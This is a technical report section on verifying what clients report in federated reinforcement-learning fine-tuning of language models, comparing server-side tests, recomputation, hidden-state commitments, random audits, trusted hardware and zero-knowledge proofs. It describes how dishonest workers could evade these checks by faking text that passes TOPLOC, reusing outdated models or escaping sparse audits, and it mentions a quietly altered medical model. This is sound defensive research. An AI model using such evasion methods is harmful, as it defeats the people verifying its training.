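In FedRLHF and Fed-GRPO, the server can rebuild each client's model from the client's update. It can then measure mean reward, reward deviation and KL divergence itself by generating responses to its own prompts, scoring them, and comparing their probabilities under the client's model and the reference policy. With 320 prompts, the KL estimate is precise enough that a server measurement of 2 nats would contradict a client's report of 4, if the client's prompts are similar to the server's. If the client dropped part of its update to save bandwidth, the server measures a slightly different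 model from the one the client reported on.

Having the server measure the divergence also stops the client from adjusting it to fit a false gain. In the earlier example, that adjustment cut the best possible detection rate from 74% to 27%. With its own measurement, the server can get close to 74%, though differences between the prompts will lower the rate somewhat.

The weights are less useful for checking the reported loss. A GRPO loss depends on the responses, the rewards and the policy at the time of the update, and the server can't recover any of these from the finished model. For a DPO client, the server can compute a loss on preference pairs it holds, but an honest client will usually report a lower loss because its model was trained on the client's own pairs.

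### Recomputing from responses

If the client also sends its prompts and responses, the server can recompute almost all the reported numbers. Running the checker again reproduces the mean reward and its deviation exactly. Passing each response through both models reproduces the KL estimate, with small discrepancies caused by differences between the client's software and the server's. If the server also has the client's settings, it can compute the loss at the first update.

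This takes much less compute time than generating the responses did, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), processing has three to five times the throughput of generation.

However, re-scoring does not show how the client obtained the responses. Suppose the client's model answers correctly about a quarter of the time. For each prompt, the client generates 32 responses, keeps only the correct ones, about eight, and reports a pass rate of 100%. The server re-scores those eight and also gets 100%.

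### Secure aggregation

These checks require the server to examine each client separately. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing to the server only the sum of the clients' values. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a basic version in which each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts.

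Suppose three clients hold the values 12, 30 and 45, and keep only the last two digits of every result. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the number 20, clients 1 and 3 on 50, and clients 2 and 3 on 7. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the agreed number to its value and the other subtracts it. The clients then send 82, 17 and 88. The server can't learn anything about a client's value from that client's number alone, but the last two digits of the sum, 187, are 87, which is also the sum of 12, 30 and 45. The full protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out. For 1,024 clients with about a million values each, it needs 1.73 times as much communication as sending the values openly.

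The privacy is valuable, but it removes every check on an individual client. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019) notes that even if the trained model reveals an attack, the server can't tell who was responsible. Averaging also hides small exaggerations. If one client in 100 exaggerates its gain by 1.0, the average rises by only 0.01. Chance alone would move the average by about 0.04 if honest clients' gains had a standard deviation of 0.4.

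A client could even double its reward deviation to gain more weight in the average, without the server seeing the change. Each client could send its deviation and its update multiplied by that deviation, and the server could divide the sum of these products by the sum of the deviations to get Fed-GRPO's weighted average. Bonawitz and colleagues use the same method to weight clients by how much data they have.

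The server can still check the group as a whole by using the square-root bound to test the clients' average gain against their average divergence, and by measuring the combined model on its own prompts. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) tries to judge individual clients from the combined model's results. Clients evaluate the combined model on their own data and report the loss, which the server uses to adjust the reputations of the clients who took part in the previous round. Since these losses measure only the combined model, the server needs many rounds with different participants to single out one client, and it has to trust the losses that clients report.

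A more limited remedy is a range proof, which shows cryptographically that a hidden value lies between set limits. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) discusses using range proofs to enforce a size limit on updates the server can't see. With pass/fail rewards, a range proof could stop a client from claiming a deviation of 5, but not from claiming 0.4 when the true value is 0.2.

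### INTELLECT-2's checks

INTELLECT-2 does not require secrecy, so its validators can recompute a lot. They begin with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 largest numbers in the final hidden state and packs their positions and values into 258 bytes, which commits the worker to those values. A validator later runs the finished text through the required model and compares the results with the committed values.

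The match can't be exact, because different machines round differently. The method uses large numbers because rounding affects them least. The validator compares each number's exponent, which gives its rough size, and rejects the response if more than 38 of the 128 differ. It also limits how much the remaining digits can differ. In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while changing the prompt caused at least 67 and using another model at least 125. The method raised no false alarms and caught all of these changes.

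The commitments reduced INTELLECT-2's generation speed by about 1%. Jaghouar and colleagues report that validators can check responses up to 100 times as fast as workers generate them. Validators checked only a random subset and usually finished within a minute.

A matching commitment shows that the required model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a worker could write any text, run it through the required model once and pass perfectly. The check may also miss very small changes to the model. Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning updates to be much harder to detect, and reinforcement learning consists of such updates. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights stay the same from one training step to the next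 at the 16-bit precision used to run the model. A worker that used the previous step's model might therefore pass.

The next two checks concern how the worker produced the text. Workers could save computing time by cutting responses short, so each response must either reach the maximum length or end with the model's end-of-sequence token. If it ends with that token, the model must have given the token a probability above 0.1. An honest worker will occasionally sample the token at a lower probability and fail the check.

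Validators also look at the probabilities of all the chosen tokens. When a model samples its own text, most of these are close to 1. If a smaller model wrote the text, a second cluster appears near 0.

A worker that kept only its correct answers would pass both checks, because the required model did write them. Karvonen and colleagues propose a method that would expose this selection. Language-model software commonly picks a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the candidate with the highest result. If the validator sets the random seed, it can repeat the choice, and in their tests over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The worker then can choose almost nothing about its responses. INTELLECT-2's published checks use a fixed seed only for selecting prompts.

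That seed is the worker's address multiplied by the training step, plus the number of batches the worker has already submitted for the step. A validator repeats the selection to confirm the worker hasn't picked easy problems or reused old ones. Consistency checks can't detect either. The seed works because all workers draw on the same public problems. A client with private prompts could commit to a list before training and reveal the ones the seed selects, but the server would then see those prompts.

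Finally, validators check that rewards and advantages fall within the preset bounds mentioned earlier. This takes almost no compute, and it is the only published check that tests the rewards, which workers calculate on their own machines. In INTELLECT-2, a response earns 1 or 0 for correctness, minus 0.0003 for each token by which it misses a target length. With targets from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens and a maximum length of about 32,000, an honest worker's rewards can be anywhere from about −9 to 1. A worker could therefore mark a wrong answer as correct and stay well within that range. The bound on advantages can be tighter, because with standard GRPO and 16 responses per prompt, no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9.

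Validators already have the responses, so they could close this gap by running the checker again. On the grail platform, which Miahi and Belilovsky also describe, validators assign the rewards themselves. Grail's proof of computation resembles TOPLOC. For every token, a worker takes the 32 largest entries of the hidden state, rounds them coarsely and condenses them into a 4-byte code. The proof for a 10,000-token response takes up 40 kilobytes, compared with about 80 for TOPLOC. Validators allow for differences between machines.

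Miahi and Belilovsky state that the proof prevents workers from using an outdated model, but they give no detection rate. Workers get a new model about every six minutes, after up to eight training steps. An outdated model would be hard to detect because, in Miahi and Belilovsky's own measurements, models eight steps apart still shared over 98% of their weights.

### Responses that the server generates

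The server can avoid many of these problems by generating the responses itself, as in APPA. It then has the probabilities under both policies and calculates the KL divergence from them, so only the groups' rewards still require trust.

In Srewa and colleagues' system, each group gives its preference predictor a few examples from its private data, so the server can't recompute the group's rewards without those examples. The server could send the same response twice and compare the scores, but a group that subtracts 0.1 from every reward would still return matching scores.

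The server also has to do most of the computing. Generation in INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much compute as training, so a server that did both would need about 5.5 times the capacity of one that only trained. The server can't do the generation if it isn't allowed to see the prompts.

### Random audits

Repeating all the clients' work would be expensive. *SENTINEL* (2026) gives the example of 320 workers, of which 160 would do nothing but repeat the work of the other 160. A server can instead recompute a random share, a, of each client's batches. If a client submits n false batches and recomputation always reveals a false one, the probability of catching the client at least once is

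1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

With a = 0.05 and n = 60, this probability is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A Fed-GRPO client takes 60 local training steps in twelve rounds, so the server would very probably catch a client that falsified every step while recomputing only three of them on average.

This works only if the client commits to its numbers for every batch before the server chooses which to audit. The averages it reports must also follow from those numbers, or it could record every batch truthfully and falsify only the averages. The calculation assumes that recomputation always reveals a false batch. If it does so only half the time, the probability of detection falls to 78%. Even if it always does, a client that falsifies only ten batches has a 60% chance of escaping detection.

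In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a similar scheme on ordinary language-model training, with models of up to 2 billion parameters. The trainer commits to the model and data at each update, and the system replays about 1% of updates at random. Detection rates matched the theory almost exactly, and in the main multi-processor tests training took at most 1.19 times as long. But if 60 updates are false, a 1% audit has only a 45% chance of catching at least one, and it takes 299 false updates for that chance to reach 95%. The scheme therefore suits long training runs better than short federated ones. It does not cover the generation of responses.

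Penalties can make up for a low audit rate. INTELLECT-2 fines workers whose files fail verification and removes them from the pool. If the server audits 5% of batches, a client that submits a false batch loses on average once the fine exceeds 19 times the gain from an undetected one.

### Checking without seeing the data

An audit normally requires the client to show its data. A trusted execution environment, a processor feature that protects a program from the rest of the machine, can avoid the need for this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that such hardware can produce signed evidence linking a program's output to its code. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports that Intel's OpenFL uses this hardware on clients' machines so that the server can confirm which code they ran before it accepts their updates.

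If the reporting program ran in such an environment, a client could not double its reported deviation afterwards without invalidating the signature, but it could still feed the program false data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that the server must also trust the hardware's manufacturer and the implementation of the protected environment.

A zero-knowledge proof lets others check cryptographically that a particular calculation gave a particular result, without trusting the hardware or seeing the private inputs. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, produced such proofs for reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Proving one score took 50 to 206 seconds, and checking the proof took 2 to 5 seconds. At that speed, a client with 2,560 responses per round would need 35 to 147 hours to prove one round's rewards, or 2 to 7 hours to prove a random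 5% of them. The proof starts from the model's numerical input, so it doesn't cover the conversion of the original text into that input.

Proofs of training are also slow to generate. Xia and colleagues cite two to four minutes to prove one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to a fixed model. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself takes, and a GRPO update on hundreds of long responses would probably take much longer to prove.

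Proofs that a model generated a text are improving quickly. One system that Xia and colleagues list handles 86 to 174 tokens per minute with models of under 300 million parameters. Another, Attestable, handles 53 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 2,560 responses of 500 tokens each would take about seven hours.

### Privacy and computing costs

| Remedy | What the server can confirm | What the client reveals | Extra computing |
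|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the client's model | Reward and KL divergence on the server's prompts | Its individual model | Server generates and scores test responses for each client |
| Recomputing from all responses | Reward and KL divergence on the client's responses | All prompts and responses | Server scores each response and runs it through both models |
| Hidden-state commitments | Which model processed the text | All prompts and responses | About 1% for the client, plus one pass per checked response |
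| Random 5% audit | The same as a full check, with some chance of missing a lie | 5% of prompts and responses | About a twentieth of a full check |
| Server-generated responses | KL divergence | Rewards only | Server does all the generation |
| Trusted execution environment | Which code produced the number | The program's output | Usually small, but needs suitable hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof of reward | That the agreed reward model gave the score | The score and some information about the model's weights | 50–206 seconds per score for the client |

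Random audits seem the best choice for public mathematics problems, because there is little to hide and rerunning the checker takes little compute. For a hospital, revealing 5% of its patients' prompts may be as unacceptable as revealing all of them. The hospital could let the server test its model instead, but a model's weights can sometimes reveal training text. If it uses secure aggregation for that reason, trusted hardware is probably the most practical way to support its individual numbers, at least until proofs require less compute.

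### What recomputation can't settle

If rewards come from private preferences, the server can confirm that the rewards were calculated correctly but not that the preferences are real. A hospital could run the agreed program in a trusted execution environment on ratings that its doctors never gave. The signature would be valid and the mean reward would be correct for those ratings, so someone would have to ask the doctors whether the ratings were theirs.

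The server's tests can also miss how the model behaves on private prompts. The medical assistant described earlier, for example, changes its advice about one drug, which is the subject of one prompt in 1,000. Even if the server's 320 test prompts had the same mix of subjects as the client's, the chance that any of them mentioned the drug would be only 27%. A server without access to the client's prompts would have no basis for including more prompts about the drug.

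Recomputing a reward also can't show whether the reward measures what people wanted, since an audit would only reproduce a faulty reward model's score. Liao and colleagues likewise caution that their proofs do not show that a reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.
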